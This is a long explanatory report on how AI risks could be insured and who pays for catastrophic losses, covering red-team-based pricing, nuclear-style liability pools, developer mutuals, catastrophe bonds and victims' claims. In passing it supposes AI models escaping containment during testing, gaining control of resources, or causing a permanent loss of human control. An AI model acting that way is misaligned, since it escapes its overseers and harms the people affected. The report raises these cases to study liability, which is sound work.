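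Insurers know more about the size of losses than about their frequency. A leak of medical records costs roughly the same to put right whether an employee or an AI agent caused it, so decades of ordinary claims are still useful for estimating the size of losses. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, can suggest how bad the worst case might be. If testers spend weeks trying to make an agent send money to a stranger and never succeed, a very large theft looks less likely, though it's still possible because criminals can try for longer.

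Premiums can also depend on features of the system. An agent that places orders is riskier than one that suggests them to a manager. Some defences against hidden instructions keep trusted commands separate from outside text by design, while others scan for suspicious wording and may miss a clever attack. Trout and colleagues want insurers to give a bigger discount for the first kind. They note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports.

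Fire insurers have based prices on features that affect risk for over a century. The Insurance Services Office, which also drafts the American AI exclusions, scores communities out of 105.5 for their fire engines, water supply and emergency communications, and property insurers charge less where the score is good. However, insurers have had many more fires than AI losses against which to check such scores.

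Company size is a poor guide to how much AI a business uses. One big firm may have a single bot that summarises documents, while another runs thousands of agents that deal with customers. Insurers could base premiums on the volume of requests to the model rather than on company size. Weil points to a precedent in workers' compensation, where the insurer sets a premium from the employer's estimated payroll and adjusts it at the end of the year to match the actual payroll.

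There is some evidence that tests can distinguish good systems from bad ones. Researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models got very different results, although the models were about equally capable, and the companies' safeguards seem to explain much of the difference. But the study didn't examine whether such results predict insurance claims. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will learn, during the first, labour-intensive years of auditing, which tests best predict claims. They consider benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, more helpful for sorting applicants than for pricing a particular product.

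The strongest precedent they offer is nuclear power. They say that by the 1970s insurers had priced nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy from very little data, and they credit much of this to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. But there were so few accidents that quite different prices could also have looked accurate. Reactors also change little over decades, so an engineer's report from last year is still useful.

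### Scenarios and expert guesses

Tests of one customer's system can't show how many customers' systems would fail together, so insurers use scenario models to estimate this. The modeller picks an event, such as an update that makes AI agents approve false invoices for two days, then works out which policyholders use the affected AI model, how much their agents can spend without approval, and which policies would pay. Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge have already built scenarios like this for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues want the AI versions to include loss estimates for a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year, because insurers can't work out how much capital to hold from a description of the event alone.

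In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues put the American losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Such figures help in estimating the size of a loss in a scenario, but its probability is still a matter of judgement.

Expert elicitation is a more organised way to collect that judgement. An insurer asks several specialists for a probability, sometimes gives more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers, and combines the results. Statisticians can defend using either an ordinary or a geometric average, but the choice can change the price. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of a claim on the developer's $1 billion layer at 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. The ordinary average is about 2 percent, for an expected loss of $20 million. The geometric average, which gives less weight to the highest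 number, is 0.8 percent, for an expected loss of $8 million.

### Is AI going wrong less often?

AIUC, Trout's employer, tried to measure whether AI is failing less often per unit of use, much as road safety researchers count deaths per mile. It built one index of incidents and one of usage, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on models.

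By 2025 incidents had risen to 3.8 times their starting level and usage to about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent. The fall also appeared in 44 of the 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two sources, so it didn't depend on any one source.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the index. It has three yearly data points, and some 2023 figures are missing. A banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented, and a lawsuit may concern a harm that never happened. Newspapers may stop reporting AI mistakes as they become routine, which would make the technology look safer than it is. The usage figures mostly describe consumers, although Trout and colleagues are mainly interested in businesses.

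The one comparison that takes both its figures from a single company is much less encouraging. OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports rose 5.1 times between 2024 and 2025 while its daily messages rose 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. Better detection may explain some of the rise in moderation.

Even if the 80 percent figure is right, it wouldn't make AI cheaper to insure overall, because insurers pay for the total number of incidents, which by this measure nearly quadrupled in two years. An insurer that kept basing its premiums on revenue or headcount could have charged about the same each year while claims increased. The index also counts a small error and a death as one incident each, so it can't show whether losses are getting larger.

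### Charging for doubt

Insurers often charge more when they are unsure of a risk. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther, who co-wrote the fuel tank study, surveyed actuaries and underwriters. Most wanted a higher premium when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when everyone agreed on it, even if the best estimate was the same.

It makes financial sense for an insurer to charge somewhat more when it is unsure of the chance of failure, because a mistaken estimate affects every policy at once. If the insurer of the thousand businesses with unrelated failures thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent, the average is still 1 percent. But the cost of a 1-in-200 year rises from $190 million to $250 million, and the total premium before expenses from $107 million to $112 million. In this example, uncertainty adds far less to the premium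 than a shared model does, though a wider range of estimates would add more.

Weil favours a surcharge for developers that are hard to inspect. This should encourage developers to disclose what they know and the insurer doesn't, such as how often their containment has failed. It won't help much when neither knows how large the risk is, because experts could see all of a developer's test results and still disagree in good faith about whether the risk is 0.1 or 5 percent.

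Weil also argues that insurers need "only a price they are prepared to stand behind", not the exact probability of a catastrophe. They have often set a price before there were any losses to study. They covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history, nuclear reactors before any had melted down, and cyber risks while the data was still coming in.

These precedents show that insurers will sell cover without a loss history, but they don't show that the first prices were right. The earlier risks were also easier to insure than AI in some ways. An insurer that covers the loss of a satellite knows roughly what the satellite is worth, and one failed launch doesn't usually lead to many other losses. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, offered narrow protection and very low limits, according to Jia and colleagues. Cyber insurers had two decades of experience when ransomware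 claims surprised them. The history therefore supports selling small AI policies now and enlarging them later more than it supports selling a developer a $1 billion layer of cover.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

Starting small and learning from claims works only if next year's risk resembles last year's. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish on its own doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. A lawsuit over an agent's mistake can take years to settle. By the time the insurer knows what the mistake cost, its customers may be using agents for quite different work.

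This is the best argument for pricing from tests, since a test measures the system as it is now. But test results also go out of date. The chain's chatbot might pass in January and receive a new model in March. Quarterly retesting, or Weil's re-underwriting after major changes, would help.

Neither would detect a change in risk caused by somebody else's AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A hospital that used no AI became easier to attack if criminals could get a similar model. Its cyber insurer could have tested all of the hospital's systems the month before without foreseeing the change.

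Old data can overstate or understate the risk. If the chatbot keeps the same job and gets a better model, it will probably make fewer mistakes than its record suggests. If the chain then lets it issue refunds and order stock, one mistake could cost far more than any wrong answer did. An insurer using only 2023 claims might therefore charge too much to cover the chatbot's advice and too little to cover its refunds and orders.

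## Who pays for losses too large for insurers

A large enough AI disaster would cost more than insurers can pay. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. They call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider them nearly uninsurable. Today's market is far smaller, and OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover. Victims would go uncompensated for losses beyond insurers' limits unless other AI companies, investors or taxpayers paid.

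A premium also gives a developer no reason to reduce the part of a loss that exceeds its policy's limit. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of cover and a 0.1 percent chance each year of a disaster. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year whether the disaster would cost $20 billion or $2 trillion, because it pays $20 billion either way. If the developer reduced the potential damage from $2 trillion to $100 billion, its premium wouldn't fall.

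In practice, governments pay for much of what insurers don't cover, because they can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry fail. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Several proposals would therefore settle beforehand who pays, and many of them borrow from the American law on nuclear accidents.

### How American nuclear plants share the bill

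Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when many people thought power companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current sums.

Each nuclear site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers. According to the pool, the $500 million is a lifetime limit, so claims from one accident reduce the coverage left for later ones. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the limit. For large AI policies, insurers quoted Trout premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit.

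If an accident costs more than the $500 million covered by insurance, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay only after an accident, and the owner of a well-run reactor owes as much per reactor as the owner of the damaged one. If that isn't enough, each owner pays a surcharge of up to 5 percent. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the insurance and these payments, about $16.3 billion. If losses exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether victims needed more.

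In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The table shows who would pay for a $30 billion accident at one reactor.

| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
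| The same owners, through the 5 percent surcharge | $0.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Taxpayers, if Congress votes the money | $13.7 billion | $30 billion |

Victims of a large nuclear accident could wait years for full payment, because U.S. law limits what reactor owners pay to $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion altogether. At that rate, collecting the owners' full share would take nearly seven years. Unless somebody advanced the money, insurers and owners would have supplied only $2.8 billion by the end of the first year. Once payments passed 15 percent of the funds, a federal court would also have to approve a plan for whom to pay first.

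The Act doesn't guarantee that the government will cover the top layer, though Trout and colleagues describe it as doing so. It commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't specify where the money would come from, so the $13.7 billion in the example would depend on a vote.

No accident has yet cost enough to call on the other owners, so the shared layer is untested. The evidence about the private layer is encouraging. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and they eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. Japan's Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because each damaged reactor would trigger its own round of charges.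 Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining costs of more than $42 billion.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that the scheme gives victims a more reliable source of money than an ordinary lawsuit would. Trout and colleagues add that the government has made a modest profit from it. That doesn't settle the argument, because an insurer that has never had a large claim also looks profitable. The government more openly helps owners of reactors too small for the shared layer. They need at most $74 million of private insurance, and the federal government pays any further damages up to a total of $560 million.

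### Why reactors may be a poor model

Allen's CSIS paper gives several reasons not to copy the nuclear law for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator. An accident happens at one plant, so officials can easily tell whether it has happened and which company is responsible. AI models are used in millions of business processes run by tens of thousands of organisations. One defect could cause losses at thousands of these organisations, with no common regulator to confirm the cause.

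AI would also be easier to oversee than nuclear power in one respect, because there are far fewer leading developers than reactors. CSIS itself says that an important share of the risk is concentrated in those developers' models. If the law made only the developer liable, as Trout proposed in 2024, officials would have to watch a handful of companies rather than millions of uses. This argument works well for a model that escapes from its developer's own tests, but less well for one whose bad advice contributes to losses at 5,000 businesses, because somebody must still decide which losses the model caused.

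A small industry also makes the shared layer harder to fund. Raising $15 billion from five developers would mean charging each $3 billion. Alphabet could pay that, but a start-up might not be able to. Allen still prefers nuclear-style layers to the alternatives, provided Congress redesigns them for AI.

The proposals below differ on who decides whether a covered event has happened, whether careful developers pay less, how much risk taxpayers take on, and whether money would still arrive if the disaster also disrupted courts and markets.

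### Three tiers, with the government on top

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for rare catastrophes. To take part, developers would have to meet safety criteria, which the government could revise as AI changed. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a scheme based on Price-Anderson.

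Stetler's industry pool would share the cost of frequent, smaller losses among AI developers, whereas the nuclear pool shares the cost of a huge accident among reactor owners. Suppose an AI disaster cost $30 billion and the developer had $500 million of private insurance. Under the nuclear rules, the rest of the industry would owe more than $15 billion before Congress had to decide anything. Under Stetler's scheme, federal reinsurance might have to cover nearly all of the remaining $29.5 billion. The government can borrow in a crisis, so the money should be available, but taxpayers would carry a much larger risk unless the government charged properly for it.

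*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring every developer to buy protection from the government, for a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk it creates. If the experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1 percent, the fee would be $1 billion a year. A private insurer with a $20 billion limit would expect to pay out only $20 million a year for the same risk. A precaution that made the disaster smaller would therefore lower the government's fee, but it wouldn't lower the insurer's premium if losses still exceeded the limit.

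Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past disasters. Trout therefore proposes scoring the experts, some of whom would work for the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. But a developer's engineers would know that high estimates could cost their employer a billion dollars a year, so the reward for honest answers would have to outweigh their incentive to give low estimates.

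### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other AI developers, rather than the government, pay for losses too large for insurers. Friedman models this on American state guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

If a developer with $20 billion caused $50 billion of harm, it would pay everything it has, and its rivals would divide the remaining $30 billion in proportion to their risk scores. A rival with half of the group's total score would owe $15 billion, one with 30 percent $9 billion, and one with 20 percent $6 billion.

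Each company would then have a reason to watch the others. A developer could no longer treat a rival's testing of dangerous models on a poorly isolated network as only the rival's problem. Developers might also share safety tools that are now hard to profit from, since making a rival safer would reduce everyone's expected bill. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety practices without fear of prosecution.

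Friedman would estimate riskiness from computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These reflect a developer's size better than its care. A developer that grew would owe more even if it also improved its containment. The main incentive for care would therefore be pressure from rivals, who might struggle to learn enough about each other's secret projects to apply it.

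The scheme could also make a developer more reckless, because its rivals would pay part of the bill. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the developer had lost everything. But a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up with a less scrupulous owner, possibly abroad. Friedman therefore considers making rivals pay sooner, either once losses reach a fixed sum or when an official decides, and treating their contribution as a loan to the developer. Friedman also points out that the incentive to be reckless already exists, because victims now bear whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay and have no influence over its safety practices.

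A severe AI disaster would probably cut the value of every AI company at once, so a start-up that depended on its investors might have to raise $6 billion when nobody would lend to it. Rivals would owe nothing until a court found the first developer liable, which could take years.

### An insurer that developers own

In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, all of AIUC, proposed that frontier developers form a mutual insurer that would also police its members' safety. They argue that courts are too slow and lack the expertise to manage AI risk, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

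Suppose five developers each pay $1 billion into a mutual and promise to pay up to $3 billion more after a disaster. If one member's model then causes $15 billion of harm, the mutual has $5 billion ready and asks each member for another $2 billion. If AI shares crash, the $5 billion should be safe as long as the mutual has kept it in safe assets, but the members might be unable to pay the other $10 billion.

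The precedents offer stronger evidence that mutual insurers can prevent losses than that they can compensate outsiders. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved the city's firefighting equipment, but its members were protecting their own houses. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which backs the American power companies' inspections of one another's plants, also protects its own members. Regulators require at least $1.06 billion of cover per site, which only this mutual sells, to stabilise and clean up the owner's plant. Neighbours with damaged property claim under Price-Anderson instead.

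Trout gives other reasons why nuclear companies police themselves well, including peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. AI developers also depend on public trust, but they compete far more directly than power companies in different regions do. A developer might not want to show an unreleased model to inspectors who answer to its rivals. The mutual might also hesitate to expel one of its five members, because it would lose a fifth of its money.

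The mutual would decide whether to pay a claim, though courts could overrule it. Its engineers could establish the facts faster than a judge, but its members would save money if it refused to pay. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with conventional insurers but don't expect those insurers to supply most of the capacity. Leung and colleagues consider mutuals most plausible in sectors where members use AI in similar ways, which fits a few frontier developers better than a mix of shops and hospitals.

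### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes doing the same with AI risk.

Suppose investors pay $100 million for a developer's bond. A separate legal entity keeps the money in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their $100 million back. If a catastrophe does occur, some or all of the money goes towards the damage.

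Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The developer would therefore pay $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover. If five developers each spent $10 million, together they would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At $500 million, the bonds would cover less than 2 percent of a $30 billion disaster.

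How well a bond works depends heavily on its trigger, the event that makes it pay. If investors pay only when a court awards damages, the trigger is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows a fast payout, but the bond might pay after a harmless incident or fail to pay after a disaster. A bond could also pay once AI losses across the whole industry pass a certain total. Nobody then has to prove which developer was at fault, but a careless company bears less of the consequences. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by setting money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability. Setting the money aside protects it from a market crash, but victims still have to wait for the court.

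An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay a higher coupon, to reward care. The price could also indicate how risky investors thought AI was. If nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil argue, the danger might be greater than regulators had assumed. But only 2 of the 10 to 14 percentage points in their estimate represent expected losses. The rest compensates investors for uncertainty, so the coupon could rise because investors had become more nervous about AI or about risk in general. Investors would also dislike that AI bonds tended to lose money when AI shares fell, although Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares.

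Trout and colleagues are less hopeful about the price signal because outside investors know so little about what happens inside AI developers. Someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. They also note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, because investors must put up the whole sum in advance and charge more as a result. Leung and colleagues see the lack of an agreed measure for triggering payouts as an obstacle.

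### A backstop like the one for terrorism

Governments have rescued insurance markets after disasters. Irish republican bombs in London in 1992 and 1993 led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism in Britain. The government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurance pool that kept commercial property in central London insurable.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $56 billion of direct losses in today's money, or roughly $150 billion including lost output, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers hurried to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders then couldn't meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so flights and major construction projects stopped. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses above a set level if the treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism.

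Both schemes now cover some cyberattacks. Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, and the American scheme applies if the treasury secretary certifies a cyberattack as terrorism. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in, however large, wouldn't qualify because nobody intended it as terrorism.

Allen wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI, but one that pays only after a layer of industry money is used up, as in the nuclear scheme. The law would have to specify which model failures count, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. As a warning, Allen cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers invoked an exclusion for acts of war in a dispute over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware. The parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. An official could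 certify an event in weeks, though politicians might press for a generous decision.

Allen says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cope, because it would never pay out. That seems too optimistic, because a promise of federal money can make insurers and developers less careful even before anyone claims it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism scheme has had this effect, and they call the scheme a straight subsidy.

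A government that promised in advance to cover these losses could ask for something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest premiums, security requirements and more openness from developers. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether models can help people build weapons, which no private tester could produce. Some preparation could start before a new backstop exists. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* argues that the government could adapt the terrorism law to measure AI risk, and Trout and colleagues want the Treasury's insurance office to commission AI disaster scenarios as part of the terrorism programme.

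Leung and colleagues think a federal backstop could pay far more than any private scheme but has the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act. If Congress waits for one, it will probably have to negotiate with insurers that have already started to withdraw, as it did in 2002.

### Damages for near misses

It is too late to punish a developer once a disaster has bankrupted it. Weil would therefore expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a wrongdoer, to cover disasters that nearly happened.

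Suppose a model escapes during testing and causes $50 million of damage before its developer stops it. A court finds that the escape had a 1 percent chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. Ordinary damages would be $50 million, and punitive damages equal to the catastrophe's expected cost would add $10 billion, which a developer with $20 billion could pay. If developers expected such awards, they would have a reason to prevent losses far larger than they could pay for.

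The award depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the court's experts estimate it at 0.1 percent, the developer owes an extra $1 billion. If they estimate it at 5 percent, the developer owes $50 billion and goes bankrupt over an accident that did $50 million of damage. American courts might also be unable to make the award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation would seldom be constitutional, and $10 billion is 200 times $50 million. Congress might get closer to Weil's aim with a regulatory fine.

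Large awards for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them from insurers and regulators, who badly need to know about them. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars want to limit or abolish punitive damages for AI catastrophes, because unpredictable awards make liability harder to insure.

### Combining the proposals

The table applies the four tests. Several answers depend on details that lawmakers or developers would still have to settle.

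| Proposal | Who decides that it pays | Do careful developers pay less? | Risk to taxpayers | If courts and markets are disrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three tiers | Probably a federal agency, for the top tier | If insurers and the government price for it | High, unless the government charges enough | The government can borrow |
| Shared residual liability | A court, or an official | Mostly through pressure from rivals | Only if rivals can't pay | Rivals may be short of money too |
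| Mutual | The mutual, subject to the courts | If members agree to it | Losses above the mutual's means | Money already in the fund is safe; promised money may not be |
| Catastrophe bonds | A court, a measured event or a total of industry losses | Yes, through the safety index | Losses above the bonds' value | Cash is ready, unless it has to wait for a court |
| Terrorism-style backstop | A named official | Only if the government sets conditions or fees | High | The government can borrow |
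| Near-miss damages | A court | Yes, if courts can estimate the risk | None directly | Pays nothing to a later disaster's victims |

Most of these schemes could work together. Trout and colleagues imagine private insurance paying first, then a mutual and catastrophe bonds, and finally the government. Payment would still be slow, because only a small part of the total money is available immediately. A government could solve this by paying victims first and collecting from developers over several years, which would also spare developers a huge bill in the middle of a crash. Taxpayers would lose money only if developers failed before repaying in full.

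### Losses that no scheme can compensate

Government compensation moves money from people who escaped a disaster to its victims. This works for a blackout in Texas, because taxpayers elsewhere still have jobs and electricity. It works much less well when nearly everyone is a victim. Trout and colleagues estimate that direct health losses from Covid-19 in the United States exceeded $10 trillion, about 600 times the cap on nuclear liability. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic on that scale, taxpayers would mostly be compensating themselves, though the money could still support the families of people who died.

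Some losses are too indirect for a liability scheme to cover. In the catastrophe scenario from Trout and colleagues, lost output far exceeds the direct damage. A waiter who lost a job in the resulting slump would have no one to sue. The government could pay unemployment benefits, but that would be ordinary public spending and would give developers no reason to be careful.

No scheme could compensate for human extinction, or for a permanent loss of control over AI that left courts and governments powerless. Investors can't price these outcomes properly, because a bond that pays out only after everyone is dead is worthless. Trout and colleagues hope that insuring lesser disasters would still help, since the same failures of containment might lead to both. That could reduce the danger, but an insurance requirement is the wrong tool if a developer is about to take a serious risk of extinction,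 and a government would need the power to stop it.

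## How affected people learn about cover and claim on it

People injured by an AI system can't claim on an insurance policy they don't know exists. No AI law appears to require companies to publish their liability cover, so an injured person would usually have to ask the company about its insurance, or sue to find out.

A deployer needs to know whether its own policy excludes AI and how much its supplier would pay after an accident. An injured person needs to know which company has cover, from which insurer, for what kind of harm, and where to send a claim. A regulator that requires insurance needs proof that the policy is still in force.

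### What a deployer can find out in advance

A business is most likely to lose its AI cover at renewal, when its insurer can add an exclusion to the new policy. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal. Some American states require insurers to warn their customers. In New York, an insurer that wants to add an exclusion to a business policy must generally give at least 60 days' notice before the old policy ends, which gives a business that reads the notice time to look for other cover. Surplus lines insurers, which sell several of the AI policies, often don't have to follow such rules.

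Most businesses rely on a broker to explain what has changed. But a broker who earns 15 percent of the shop's $2,000 premium makes $300 a year, which doesn't pay for many hours of reading exclusions, so the shop may have to raise the subject itself. The commentary on Mondaq recommends asking the broker whether a policy excludes losses caused by AI or pays less for them. It also recommends specifying in contracts who would pay if a supplier's AI escaped and damaged the business's systems.

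The National Law Review commentary on the *Raine* case reports that insurers are adding questions about AI to their application forms, and advises businesses to take them seriously. If a shop forgets about the chatbot on its website and says it uses no AI, the insurer could have a reason to refuse a later claim.

Some businesses learn about cover through the companies that sell them technology. Google Cloud, for example, puts its customers in touch with partner insurers that cover AI run on Google's systems. A developer that seeks an AIUC-1 certificate will also hear about AIUC's insurance. Both routes offer cover when a business is buying or building an AI system, which is a sensible time to consider it. But a shop that buys cover through one technology company may still have no cover for a chatbot from another.

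### What a certificate of insurance proves

In the United States, a supplier usually proves it is insured with a certificate of insurance, a one-page form that lists its policies with their insurers, dates and limits. The hardware shop could ask its software supplier for one before putting the chatbot on its website.

The standard certificate has no section for exclusions, so the shop couldn't tell from it whether a general liability policy with a $1 million limit excludes generative AI. To check, the shop would need the policy's endorsements, the pages that change its standard terms. The certificate also describes the policy only as it stood on the day the broker issued it. If the supplier stops paying its premium in March, a certificate dated January will still show cover until December. Earlier claims may also have used up part of the limit. The form states that it gives its holder no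 rights, so the shop couldn't make the insurer pay by producing it.

Additional-insured status is worth more, because it makes the shop an insured under the supplier's policy. The National Law Review commentary advises businesses facing AI claims to check whether a supplier was required to name them as additional insureds. If the neighbour sued the shop because of a fault in the chatbot, the supplier's insurer might have to defend the shop and pay the damages. The contract's $3,000 limit on what the supplier owes wouldn't necessarily apply to what the insurer owed the shop.

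Businesses covered as additional insureds under a supplier's policy usually share one limit with the supplier and each other. If a faulty update left four shops owing $500,000 each and the supplier's policy had a $1 million limit, the policy would pay only half of the $2 million. An AI exclusion in the policy would normally apply to the shops as well, and many policies give an additional insured no more cover than its contract with the supplier requires. Small shops may not have the bargaining power to get such cover written into their contracts.

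### Proof for a regulator

A regulator that relied on certificates would have the same problem with cancelled policies. In American trucking, the regulator learns of cancellations from the insurer. Under Part 387 of the federal motor carrier regulations, the insurers of most interstate trucking companies that carry goods for hire file proof of cover with the regulator and must give it 30 days' notice before cancelling. The regulator can then stop the company from operating before its cover runs out.

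Anyone can look up a trucking company's insurer in the government's records. The policy has a clause requiring the insurer to pay members of the public injured through the company's negligence, up to the required minimum, even if the company broke the policy's conditions. The insurer can then recover the money from the company.

A scheme for AI developers could copy most of the system used for trucking. That system would suit developers better than a vehicle register because its records are organised by company, so nobody has to identify a particular truck. The regulator would also need to see the exclusions. If a developer's $2 billion policy excluded accidents during testing, it would be in force but would not cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

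Trout and colleagues want insurance regulators to collect figures on AI cover, possibly including the number of policies in force and the share of premiums paid out in claims. Regulators could use those totals to see whether the market was growing, but not to check whether a particular developer had let its policy lapse. The totals also wouldn't help an injured person find that developer's insurer.

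### How injured people find insurers in other industries

Motor insurance has the most developed system for identifying an insurer. Article 23 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/103/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires each member country to keep a register that links number plates to insurance policies. A 2021 revision kept this requirement, according to the amended text in Better Regulation's *Article 23 Information centres*. An injured cyclist who noted a car's number plate can ask an information centre for the insurer's name. The register includes the end dates of expired policies, which helps people who start looking months after an accident.

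The cyclist can then claim from the insurer without suing the driver first, which lawyers call direct action. The European Union adopted it in 2000 for people injured in another member country, and Article 18 of the 2009 directive gives it to anyone injured by an insured vehicle. Article 13 bars the insurer from refusing to pay an innocent victim because the driver had no licence or the car failed to meet technical safety rules.

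Article VII of the 1992 convention on liability for oil pollution requires a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo to be insured and to have a certificate on board that names its insurer or guarantor. People who suffer pollution damage can claim directly from that insurer, even if the shipowner is bankrupt. The United States has a similar certificate system under its Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

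The law can let injured people claim directly from a liability insurer even when the insurance is voluntary. Article L124-3 of France's insurance code gives them this right under liability policies generally. If the hardware shop were in France, the neighbour could claim for the burnt car from the shop's insurer, within the terms of the policy. In most American states, the neighbour would first have to win or settle a case against the shop. Louisiana long allowed direct suits against insurers but restricted them in 2024.

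Americans can find out about a defendant's insurance once they have sued. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires defendants to hand over any policy that might pay the judgment, early in the case and without being asked. Since 2022, New York's courts have also required defendants to disclose contact details for whoever is handling the claim and the amount left under the policy limit. California's rules let the family in the *Raine* case ask about OpenAI's policies. But other injured people don't see what one plaintiff receives, and people deciding whether a lawsuit is worth the cost need the information earlier. Florida goes further and requires liability insurers to disclose their cover, including a copy of the policy, within 30 days of a claimant's written request.

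Britain's main rule, the UK Parliament's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010*, transfers an insolvent company's rights against its liability insurer to the person it harmed. The Act took effect on 1 August 2016, according to the law firm CMS's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010* (2023). If the hardware shop were in England and went bankrupt after the worse fire, the family could sue the insurer directly. One court could decide both whether the shop was liable and whether its policy covered the fire.

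The family could first send a written request for information about the shop's cover. Under the UK Act's first schedule, the recipient would have 28 days to provide what they could. If the shop hadn't notified the insurer of the claim, the family could do so, and their notice would count as the shop's. The insurer could still use any defence the shop had, rely on the policy's exclusions and deduct unpaid premiums. The Act doesn't help while the shop is solvent, when its owners can generally keep their insurance details private.

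Article 10 of the European Union motor directive requires every country to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Victims apply to it directly and don't have to show that the driver can't pay. For unidentified vehicles, countries may exclude property damage unless the body has also paid for a significant injury in the same accident. Without this exclusion, a driver who hit a wall could claim for the damage by blaming an unidentified vehicle.

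### When nobody knows whose AI it was

The victim often doesn't need to know which AI was involved. The neighbour can sue the hardware shop without knowing who trained its chatbot, and a rejected job applicant can sue an employer without knowing who made its hiring software. In both cases the deployer's insurance may be enough. A product's label can also show the victim whom to sue. Andrews reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, is suing Google because Google's AI-written search summaries falsely said Wolf River was a defendant in a lawsuit, and a customer cancelled a contract as a result. Google puts its name on those summaries, so Wolf River knew who was responsible for them.

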